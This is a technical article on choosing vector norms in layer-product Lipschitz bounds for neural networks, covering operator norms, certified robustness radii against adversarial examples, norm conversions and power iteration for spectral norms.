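# Choosing the vector norm in layer-product Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

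## The layer-product bound and where a norm enters

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a neural network, it measures sensitivity. If the constant is 5, an input change of size 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5. People study the constant mainly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A small enough constant rules them out. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use a test based on the difference between the correct class's score and another class's score. If this difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most $k$ and the correct class leads by more than $k\varepsilon$, then no input change of size $\varepsilon$ can bring the other class level.

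The test remains valid when $k$ is larger than the true constant, but it certifies fewer inputs. We can therefore replace the true constant, which is very hard to compute, with an upper bound, which is easy to obtain. The upper bound that takes the least computation is a product of one number per layer. Both the constant and the bound depend on how we measure the size of a change.

### Measuring a change

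A norm assigns a length to a vector. Three of them matter in this subject:

$$\|v\|_1=\sum_i |v_i|,\qquad \|v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2},\qquad \|v\|_\infty=\max_i |v_i|.$$

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms all belong to the family of ℓp norms, defined by $\|v\|_p=(\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$ for $p\ge 1$, with the maximum $\max_i |v_i|$ as the limiting case ℓ∞. They can give very different sizes for the same change. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image by 0.1 produces a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. If only one pixel changes by 0.1, the size is 0.1 in all three norms.

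A Lipschitz constant needs one norm for the input, $\alpha$, and one for the output, $\beta$:

$$L(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha}.$$

Jordan and Dimakis, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the Lipschitz constant so that the input and output norms can differ, though most authors use the same ℓp norm for both. If the output is a single number, every ℓp norm of it equals its absolute value, so only the input norm needs to be chosen.

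For a matrix $W$ the corresponding quantity is the operator norm, the most that $W$ can stretch a vector:

$$\|W\|_p=\max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\|Wv\|_p}{\|v\|_p}.$$

### Deriving the product bound

A feed-forward network alternates affine layers with an activation function $\sigma$. The $i$-th affine layer computes $T_i(x)=W_ix+b_i$, where $W_i$ is a weight matrix and $b_i$ is a bias vector. The activation function acts on each coordinate separately and is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With $m$ affine layers, the network is $f=T_m\circ\sigma\circ T_{m-1}\circ\cdots\circ\sigma\circ T_1$.

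For an affine layer $T(x)=Wx+b$, the bias cancels in the difference $T(x)-T(y)=W(x-y)$. Since $x-y$ can be any vector, the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly the operator norm of $W$. Earlier work had established this for ℓ2, and *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gave it explicitly for general $p$.

For the activation, start with single numbers. ReLU satisfies $|\sigma(s)-\sigma(t)|\le|s-t|$, which makes it 1-Lipschitz on the real line. Apply it to two vectors $u$ and $v$, and each coordinate of $\sigma(u)-\sigma(v)$ is at most as large, in absolute value, as the same coordinate of $u-v$. Shrinking the coordinates of a vector cannot increase their sum, their root sum of squares or their maximum, nor any other ℓp norm. Hence

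$$\|\sigma(u)-\sigma(v)\|_p\le\|u-v\|_p\quad\text{for every } p.$$

The two sides are equal when all the coordinates of $u$ and $v$ are positive, so ReLU's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 "regardless of the choice of p", as Huster and colleagues put it. *MaxGain* (2018) makes the same statement about common activation functions.

Some popular activations have Lipschitz constants above 1. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU, compared with 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. By the coordinate argument, each constant is the same in every ℓp norm. Ten layers of GELU would multiply the bound by about 3.4 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alike, so they would not affect a comparison between these norms.

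What remains is to chain the steps. If $h$ stretches differences by at most $a$ and $g$ by at most $b$, then $g\circ h$ stretches them by at most $ab$. Going through the network from input to output gives the product bound for activations with constant at most 1:

$$L(f)\le\|W_m\|_p\,\|W_{m-1}\|_p\cdots\|W_1\|_p.$$

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) states the bound in this form for both fully connected and convolutional networks, since a convolution is also a linear map and has a matrix. The argument requires every component to have a finite Lipschitz constant. As Luo and colleagues point out, dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers, usually has none over the whole input space, so the product gives no global bound for an ordinary transformer.

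Biases have dropped out and ReLU contributes a factor of 1 in any norm, so the choice of norm affects the bound only through the weight matrices. The input and output norms are part of the definition of $L(f)$, so changing them also changes the true constant. The hidden-layer norms do not appear in that definition and are used only in the proof. The chaining argument works with a different ℓp norm at each hidden layer, provided that we measure each layer's output and the next layer's input in the same norm.

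### Why the ℓ2 version is the familiar one

The ℓ2 operator norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an early paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) bounded a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, write that this was, to their knowledge, the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues also warned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

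The spectral version is still the default, although nothing in the derivation above favours ℓ2. In their survey, Luo and colleagues use "Lipschitz" to mean Lipschitz in ℓ2 unless they say otherwise. They prove the composition rule for every $p$ and define constants with different norms at input and output, but their corollary for feed-forward networks gives only the spectral product. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) derives the bound for general $p$ and then uses ℓ2. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026), on networks that approximate solutions of partial differential equations, instead uses ℓ∞ for its Lipschitz estimates. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) call ℓ2-based norms "more standard" but argue that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are in some cases preferable.

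### Gradients and the formal Lipschitz constant

To judge how much the product overshoots, one needs a closer description of the true constant, and the gradient supplies it. At a given input each hidden ReLU unit is either on (it receives a positive number, and its derivative is 1) or off (derivative 0). Write the derivatives of hidden layer $r$ along the diagonal of a matrix $D_r(x)$, with zeros elsewhere. The chain rule then gives

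$$\nabla f(x)=W_m\,D_{m-1}(x)\,W_{m-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1.$$

Only the 0/1 matrices depend on the input, so a ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs that share an on/off pattern. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm among these linear maps.

With a single output, the matrix is one row, the gradient $g$, and its operator norm is the largest value of $g\cdot v$ over input changes $v$ of length 1. If length is measured in ℓ∞, every coordinate can change by up to 1, so the best $v$ changes each coordinate by 1 in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. The result is $\sum_i|g_i|$, the ℓ1 norm of $g$. In ℓ1, the sizes of the changes must add up to 1, so the best $v$ changes only a coordinate where $|g_i|$ is largest, and the result is the ℓ∞ norm of $g$. In ℓ2, the best $v$ points along $g$, and the result is the ℓ2 norm of $g$. The norm of $g$ that results from a given input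 norm is called the dual of that norm.

ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the Lipschitz constant still equals the largest gradient norm, for arbitrary input and output norms, if one lets the gradient at a kink be any average of the limits of nearby gradients. Software can still return the wrong slope at a kink. For example, the function $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 and so returns a slope of 2 at $x=0$. Jordan and Dimakis also showed that the networks for which the chain rule can fail in this way form a set of measure zero among all parameter settings.

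The hard part of the maximum is knowing which on/off patterns some input produces. A common simplification is to allow them all:

$$K(f)=\max_{D_1,\dots,D_{m-1}}\|W_m\,D_{m-1}\,W_{m-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1\|_p,$$

where each $D_r$ ranges over every diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, named this the formal global Lipschitz constant, "formal" because it treats the hidden units as independent of one another. Pintore and Després let the diagonal entries take any value between 0 and 1, which also covers smooth activations, and observed that the maximum sits at zeros and ones anyway, by convexity. The three quantities then fall into order, in any ℓp norm:

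$$L(f)\;\le\;K(f)\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_p.$$

The left inequality holds because the maximum includes every pattern that an input produces. The right inequality holds because the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones has norm at most 1.

Either inequality can be strict. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ is a function of one number in which each unit adds a slope of 1 where it is on. The first unit is on only for $x>1$ and the second only for $x<-1$, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant is 2 because it includes the pattern with both units on, which no input produces. If both biases change from −1 to +1, both units are on between −1 and 1, where the slope is 2, so the true constant doubles. The weights haven't changed, so any bound that uses only the weights, including the formal constant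 and the product, stays the same.

Huster and colleagues give an example where the gap is instead between the formal constant and the product. The absolute value, written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has a formal constant equal to its true constant, 1, but its ℓ∞ product is 2. They proved that no ReLU network computing $|x|$ has an ℓ∞ product below 2.

Computing $L(f)$ exactly, rather than bounding it, is NP-hard. Scaman and Virmaux showed this for ℓ2, even with a single hidden layer, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extended the result to every ℓp norm, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞. With two hidden layers, approximating the constant within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, according to the summary of known results in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026).

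The formal constant is also hard to compute. Trying every pattern takes $2^n$ evaluations for $n$ hidden units, or about $10^{150}$ for the 500-unit network that Huster and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. For one hidden layer and ℓ∞ input changes, Wang and colleagues proved that computing the constant exactly is intractable in general, though a polynomial-time method gets within a factor of 1.783. The product bound needs only one matrix norm per layer.

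### An example network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out completely:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad w_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the four on/off patterns occurs for some input. When both units are on, the gradient is $(1,1)-(1,-1)=(0,2)$. When a unit is off, its term drops out. The last three columns of the table give the length of each gradient in the dual of the stated input norm.

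| Sample input | Units on | Gradient | Input in ℓ∞ | Input in ℓ2 | Input in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | both | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | first only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | second only | (−1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest entry in each of these columns is 2, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2 for all three input norms. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) attain it in each case. Moving from the first to the second raises the output from 0 to 1, and the input change has length 0.5 in all three norms because only one coordinate changes. The formal constant is also 2 because every pattern occurs.

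With one norm used throughout, the product bound is 4 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. The true constant is 2 in all three norms, so the ℓ2 and ℓ1 bounds are exact, while the ℓ∞ bound has a looseness factor (the bound divided by the true constant in the same norms) of 2. Since this network has no infeasible patterns, the excess arises entirely between the formal constant and the product. The ℓ∞ bound is not always looser than the other two. For the absolute-value network above, the product is 2 and the true constant is 1 in all three norms.

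## Choosing the norms at the input and the output

The example network has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in all three input norms, but for most functions the constant depends on the norm. The linear function $3x_1-4x_2$ has gradient $(3,-4)$, so its constant is 7 if we measure input changes in ℓ∞, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ1. All three constants are correct, but each bounds the output change relative to a different measure of input change, so whoever needs the guarantee has to decide which measure matters before computing the constant.

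### The threat model fixes the input norm

A threat model is the set of input changes that a guarantee must cover. It is usually a ball of all changes $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, for a stated norm and radius. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that robustness has no meaning until one defines a small change.

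An ℓ∞ ball limits each coordinate separately, so it suits a small change to every pixel, or sensors that are each accurate to within 0.1. The ball includes the case where all the sensors are off by the full 0.1 at once, each in the most harmful direction.

An ℓ2 ball limits the sum of squares of the disturbance, which is its energy in signal processing. A change of length $\varepsilon$ can fall entirely on one coordinate or spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, with $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ on each.

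An ℓ1 ball limits the total absolute change to $\varepsilon$. One coordinate can again change by the full $\varepsilon$, but if the change is spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, each can change by only $\varepsilon/d$. An ℓ1 ball suits a table of counts in which someone can add or remove at most ten entries in total, perhaps all in the same cell.

Work on adversarial examples mostly considers ℓ∞ and ℓ2, according to Wang and colleagues. Authors often choose between them by convention. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses ℓ2 because it is one of the most common measures, and *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) gives much the same reason for using ℓ∞. Following convention makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, but it doesn't show that the norm ball matches the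 input changes that will occur in deployment.

### The constant as a largest gradient

For a single output, as in the example network, the constant is the largest gradient, measured in the dual of the input norm. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where $1/p+1/q=1$ and $1/\infty$ counts as 0. Hölder's inequality states that

$$|g\cdot v|\le\|g\|_q\,\|v\|_p,$$

and for every $g$ some direction $v$ gives equality.

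Now move from $x$ to $y$ in a straight line. The output change is the integral of the gradient along the line, multiplied by $y-x$, so it is at most the largest $\|\nabla f\|_q$ on the line times $\|y-x\|_p$. In the other direction, a very short step from a point with a large gradient, taken in the best direction $v$, stretches the input change by almost exactly $\|\nabla f\|_q$. Together these give

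$$L(f)=\sup_x\|\nabla f(x)\|_q.$$

Latorre and colleagues prove this for differentiable functions on an open convex set. Convexity matters because the straight line between any two points must stay inside the set. For example, a function that equals 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has zero gradient everywhere on its domain, yet its Lipschitz constant is positive. Their theorem does not cover ReLU networks, but Jordan and Dimakis's result does.

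### From a score margin to a safe radius

A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin $m$ at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the bound to the scores rather than the probabilities.

Suppose that $L$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector $F$, with ℓp at both the input and the output. The prediction then cannot change as long as

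$$\|\delta\|_p<\frac{m}{2^{\,1-1/p}\,L}.$$

Luo and colleagues prove this for every $p$. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ any other class. The difference $F_c-F_j$ is the score vector multiplied by a row vector that has $1$ in position $c$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That row vector has ℓq norm $2^{1/q}=2^{1-1/p}$. By Hölder's inequality, the difference changes by at most $2^{1-1/p}$ times the ℓp norm of the change in the score vector, which is at most $L\|\delta\|_p$. If $2^{1-1/p}L\|\delta\|_p < m$, then $F_c$ stays above $F_j$.

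| Norm at input and output | Factor $2^{1-1/p}$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | $m/L$ |
| ℓ2 | $\sqrt2$ | $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | $m/(2L)$ |

The factors depend on how a change in the score vector can be split between the two scores. If the vector moves by 1 in ℓ1, the drop in the top score and the rise in the rival score add up to at most 1. In ℓ2 the worst case is an equal split, with each score moving by $1/\sqrt2$, so the gap closes by $\sqrt2$. In ℓ∞ each score can move by the full 1, and the gap closes by 2. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, put the same factor in the numerator, as $2^{1/p}/2$.

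With input changes measured in ℓ2 and score changes in ℓ∞, the radius is $m/(2L)$ in ℓ2, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant for that pair of norms. The factor of 2 depends only on the output norm.

The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a network that is confidently wrong at an input makes the same wrong prediction throughout the certified ball.

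### Bounding the score difference directly

The formula above is a product bound with one extra layer, which subtracts one score from another and has norm $2^{1-1/p}$. Multiplying that layer into the last weight matrix before taking norms gives a bound that is at least as tight, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms.

Tsuzuku and colleagues do this for ℓ2. Let $w_i$ be the row of the last weight matrix that produces score $i$, and let $L_{\text{sub}}$ bound the constant of everything before that layer. No other class can overtake $c$ if, for every $j\ne c$,

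$$F_c(x)-F_j(x)\ \ge\ L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_c-w_j\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The gain is large when the rows have much in common. For example, if two classes have rows $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the matrix has spectral norm 4.24, so the general formula gives $\sqrt2\times4.24=6$. The difference of the rows is $(0,2)$, with length 2, so the direct bound certifies three times the radius. The shared entry 3 changes both scores equally, so it cannot affect which is higher, but it still increases the matrix norm. In ℓ∞ the matrix norm is 4 and the general formula gives 8, compared with 2 for the difference, so the direct bound certifies a radius four times as large.

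Bounding each score separately does not solve this. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) begins with a version that adds the constants of the two scores, which assumes that the leader falls and the rival rises as fast as possible at the same time. In the example above, the sum is $3.16+3.16=6.32$ in ℓ2, slightly more than the general formula gives. The paper then gives a tighter version that bounds the difference of the two scores.

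With a separate constant $L_{cj}$ for each pair of classes, the certified radius is the smallest value of $(F_c-F_j)/L_{cj}$ over the rival classes $j$. The class that sets the radius may not be the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up trails by 2 with a constant of 1 and another class trails by 3 with a constant of 3, the ratios are 2 and 1, so the other class limits the radius to 1. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses these pairwise constants in a general ℓp norm, and notes that training for a larger score margin does not necessarily move the decision boundary further from the input.

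The extra computation is small if only the last layer differs between pairs. Ten classes make 45 pairs, which all share $L_{\text{sub}}$, so each pair adds only the norm of one row. Each pair's difference is a single number, so there is no longer an output norm to choose.

We can illustrate both calculations with the example network by treating $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ as the scores of two classes, so that $f$ is their difference. At the input $(0,1)$ the scores are 1 and 0, so the margin is 1. The nearest tie is at $(-0.5,0.5)$, where both scores are 0.

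| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True constant of the score vector | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Radius from the general formula | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True constant of the difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Radius from the difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the nearest tie | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Using the difference doubles the ℓ∞ radius, which then equals the true distance. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii don't change here and still fall short, because the steepest gradient, $(0,2)$, occurs where both units are on, a region that doesn't contain the input. Around $(0,1)$ the gradient is $(1,1)$, and its dual norms would give the true distances, 0.71 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1. As Leino and colleagues point out, a constant that holds only inside the ball around the input is enough for a certificate, but unlike the product bound, it has to be computed again for every new input.

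### Converting a guarantee from one norm to another

Sometimes the available bound is in one norm and the threat model in another. For a vector with $d$ coordinates,

$$\|v\|_\infty\le\|v\|_2\le\|v\|_1,\qquad \|v\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty,\qquad \|v\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|v\|_2.$$

The first inequality holds because the largest squared entry is one term of $\sum v_i^2$. The second holds because expanding $(\sum|v_i|)^2$ gives all the squares plus nonnegative cross terms. The third holds because none of the $d$ squares exceeds the largest one. The last is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the vector of absolute values and a vector of ones. The first two are equalities when only one coordinate is nonzero, and the last two are equalities when all coordinates have the same absolute value.

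It follows that the ℓ1 ball of radius $r$ lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius $r$, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius $r$. A guarantee for the ℓ∞ ball therefore covers the other two at the same radius. In the opposite direction the radius has to shrink:

| Guarantee of radius $r$ in | Covers in ℓ∞ | Covers in ℓ2 | Covers in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |
| ℓ2 | $r/\sqrt d$ | $r$ | $r$ |
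| ℓ1 | $r/d$ | $r/\sqrt d$ | $r$ |

The guarantee alone does not imply any larger radii. For example, if every coordinate changes by $r/\sqrt d$, the change has ℓ2 length exactly $r$, so any larger cube extends outside the ℓ2 ball.

A conversion that keeps the radius can still certify a much smaller radius than a direct calculation would. Suppose the score difference is the sum of all $d$ coordinates, with margin $m$. Its gradient is all ones, so the direct radii are $m/d$ in ℓ∞, $m/\sqrt d$ in ℓ2 and $m$ in ℓ1. Converting the ℓ∞ guarantee to ℓ2 gives $m/d$, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$, while converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is exact. If the score difference is a single coordinate, all three direct radii equal $m$. The conversion from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is then exact, while the one from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ gives $m/\sqrt d$, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

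The same inequalities let us convert Lipschitz constants from one norm to another and change norms between layers in a proof. For a single output, the ℓ∞ constant is at least the ℓ2 constant and at most $\sqrt d$ times as large. Wang and colleagues consider bounds converted this way too loose to be useful in practice.

### The CIFAR-10 case

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d=3072$ and $\sqrt d\approx55.4$. According to Leino and colleagues, earlier work commonly certified an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1.

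Dividing by 55.4 leaves a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255. The converted guarantee does not cover changing every value at once by even that amount.

In the other direction, changing every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of $55.4\times8/255\approx1.74$. An ℓ2 guarantee would need a radius about 12 times as large as 36/255 to cover all such changes. The ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 contains changes of 8/255 to at most 20 of the 3072 values, since $8\sqrt{20}\approx35.8$. It also contains a change of 36/255 to a single value, which an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes, so neither guarantee implies the other.

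The converted guarantee weakens as images grow. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, with $d=12{,}288$, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees only about 0.32/255 in ℓ∞.

Randomized smoothing has a similar limit. It certifies a prediction by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and normally gives ℓ2 guarantees. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that it cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees at radii above the order of $1/\sqrt d$.

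### Mistakes in reading and reporting a bound

Lipschitz constants in different norms are not comparable. The function that sums 3072 coordinates has a constant of 3072 for ℓ∞ inputs, 55.4 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. A network with a reported constant of 50 in ℓ2 is therefore not necessarily smoother than one with a reported constant of 500 in ℓ∞.

Even when the norms are the same, a classifier with a smaller constant is not necessarily more robust. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the constant and the margin by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. A fairer comparison is to fix the norm and a radius $\varepsilon$, then measure the fraction of test inputs that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Brau and colleagues call this fraction certified robust accuracy.

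Leaving out the output norm can make a guarantee false. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 4 and someone reports a bound of 10 for ℓ∞ inputs. If the output norm is also ℓ∞, the certified radius is $4/20=0.2$. A reader who takes 10 as the Lipschitz constant of a score difference would claim 0.4, twice what the bound supports. The output norm also affects the constant, because with 10 classes the ℓ1 length of a score change can be 10 times its ℓ∞ length.

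Input normalisation is easy to overlook because it often sits in the data-loading code, outside the network. It typically replaces each coordinate $x_i$ with $z_i=(x_i-\mu_i)/s_i$, where $\mu_i$ is a mean and $s_i$ a standard deviation. If every $s_i$ is 0.25, this step multiplies all differences by 4. A network with Lipschitz constant 3 in $z$ then has constant 12 in $x$, and a certified radius of 0.2 in $z$ becomes 0.05 in $x$. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) applies the same rule to a network's first stage. If that stage stretches differences by a factor of at most $L$, a radius $R$ certified after it becomes $R/L$ at the input.

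When the $s_i$ differ, a ball in $x$ is no longer a ball in $z$. Multiplying the network's constant by the largest $1/s_i$, which is the norm of the normalisation step in every ℓp, still gives a valid bound. Dividing column $i$ of the first weight matrix by $s_i$ before taking the norm usually gives a tighter one. For example, if a linear function has gradient $(3,1)$ in $z$ and $s=(0.5,0.1)$, its gradient in $x$ is $(6,10)$. Its ℓ∞ constant in $x$ is therefore 16, whereas multiplying the separate constants gives $4\times10=40$. Tsuzuku and colleagues treat batch normalisation inside the network in the same way. After training, batch normalisation multiplies by a fixed diagonal matrix, which one can combine with the neighbouring convolution before computing the norm.

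### Whether any ℓp ball is realistic

One objection is that no ℓp ball contains the changes that matter in practice. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person, but every pixel switches between black and white, which is the largest possible change in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. A ball can also include changes that should alter the answer. For example, erasing the decimal point from a scanned price affects very few pixels, so it can be small in ℓ2 or ℓ1.

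Latorre and colleagues defend ℓ∞ by arguing that networks robust in ℓ∞ are also robust under more plausible measures of what people can see. They cite a 2019 paper by Wong and colleagues on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move across the image and how far. Zhang and colleagues also describe ℓ∞ as a more realistic setting than ℓ2.

This defence describes how trained networks behave and does not extend the certificate. Moving one white pixel one place sideways on a black background is a small change in Wasserstein distance, but its ℓ∞ size is 1, far outside any ball that a certificate is likely to cover. A network may well withstand such a change, but an ℓ∞ bound cannot prove it.

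The margin argument works for any measure of input change, as long as one can bound how fast the score differences grow with it. Text needs a different measure because ℓp norms do not apply directly to sequences of characters. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a 2024 method that uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. LipsLev bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant for sequences and divides the layer's output by that bound, so the classifier has a constant of at most 1 in Levenshtein distance.

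## Computing the norm of each layer

Once the input and output norms are fixed, the product bound requires an operator norm for every weight matrix. For ℓ1, this is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column, and for ℓ∞, the largest in any row. For ℓ2, it is the largest singular value, which software can only approximate. To certify the bound, the approximation must never be smaller than the true value.

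### Row sums and column sums

Take ℓ∞ first. If every coordinate of $v$ is at most 1 in absolute value, then output $i$ of $Wv$ satisfies

$$\Big|\sum_j W_{ij}v_j\Big|\le\sum_j|W_{ij}|\,|v_j|\le\sum_j|W_{ij}|.$$

No output can therefore exceed the largest absolute row sum. To reach it, pick the row with the largest sum and, as with the gradient of a single output, set each $v_j$ to $+1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of $W_{ij}$. So

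$$\|W\|_\infty=\max_i\sum_j|W_{ij}|,$$

which is why it is also known as the row-sum norm.

For ℓ1, write $Wv$ as a combination of the columns $w_j$ of $W$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|Wv\|_1=\Big\|\sum_j v_jw_j\Big\|_1\le\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|_1\le\|v\|_1\,\max_j\|w_j\|_1.$$

If column $j$ of $W$ has the largest sum of absolute values, the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere gives equality. So $\|W\|_1$, also called the column-sum norm, equals that sum.

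As an example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&3\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The absolute row sums are 6 and 2, and the absolute column sums are 1, 3 and 4. The sign vector $(1,-1,1)$ gives the output $(6,-2)$, whose ℓ∞ norm is 6. The coordinate vector $(0,0,1)$ gives $(3,-1)$, whose ℓ1 norm is 4.

Both calculations read each weight once. The main practical risk is using the transposed matrix by mistake. PyTorch stores a dense layer's weights with one row per output, while Keras stores them with one row per input, so code that sums along rows returns the ℓ∞ norm in PyTorch and the ℓ1 norm in Keras. The spectral norm is the same for a matrix and its transpose, so people who have only worked in ℓ2 may never have had to check the orientation.

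The signs of the matrix entries don't affect either sum, but they can affect the spectral norm, which is the norm used for ℓ2. Pintore and Després give the example of the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Its spectral norm is $\sqrt2$, but replacing the $-1$ with $1$ raises it to 2.

### Other values of p

The remaining ℓp norms have no comparable formula. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the norm to relative error $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in the matrix size and $1/\epsilon$. This holds for every rational $p\ge1$ except 1 and 2, even if every matrix entry is $-1$, 0 or 1. For $p>2$, *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) proves that approximating the norm within any fixed constant factor is also NP-hard. The norm is easier to compute for matrices without negative entries, for which *Approximating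 q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) cites a 1974 method, but trained weight matrices have entries of both signs.

A certificate needs only an upper bound, and a cheap one exists for every $p$:

$$\|W\|_p\le\|W\|_1^{1/p}\,\|W\|_\infty^{1-1/p}.$$

This bound follows from applying Hölder's inequality to each row. It can be loose, and because the norm itself is hard to approximate, there is no general way to tell how loose it is. This is a good reason to choose the 1-, 2- or ∞-norm unless the threat model requires another.

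### Power iteration

Since $\|Wv\|_2^2=v^\top W^\top Wv$, the spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate it, works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector $v$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute $u=Wv$.
3. Compute $W^\top u$, scale it to length 1, and make it the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then report $s=\|Wv\|_2$.

To see why this works, let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots$ be the singular values of $W$, and write $v$ as a sum of orthogonal unit eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ with coefficients $c_i$. One pass multiplies each $c_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$ and then rescales $v$. This multiplies the ratio $c_i/c_1$ by $(\sigma_i/\sigma_1)^2$, so $v$ turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Convergence is slow if $\sigma_2$ is close to $\sigma_1$.

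For a vector of length 1, $s^2=\sum_i c_i^2\sigma_i^2$, which is a weighted average of the squared singular values. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so $s\le\sigma_1$ at every pass. For example, for the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 and the starting direction $(1,10)$, the first five estimates are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78, 1.98 and 1.999, all below the true norm of 2.

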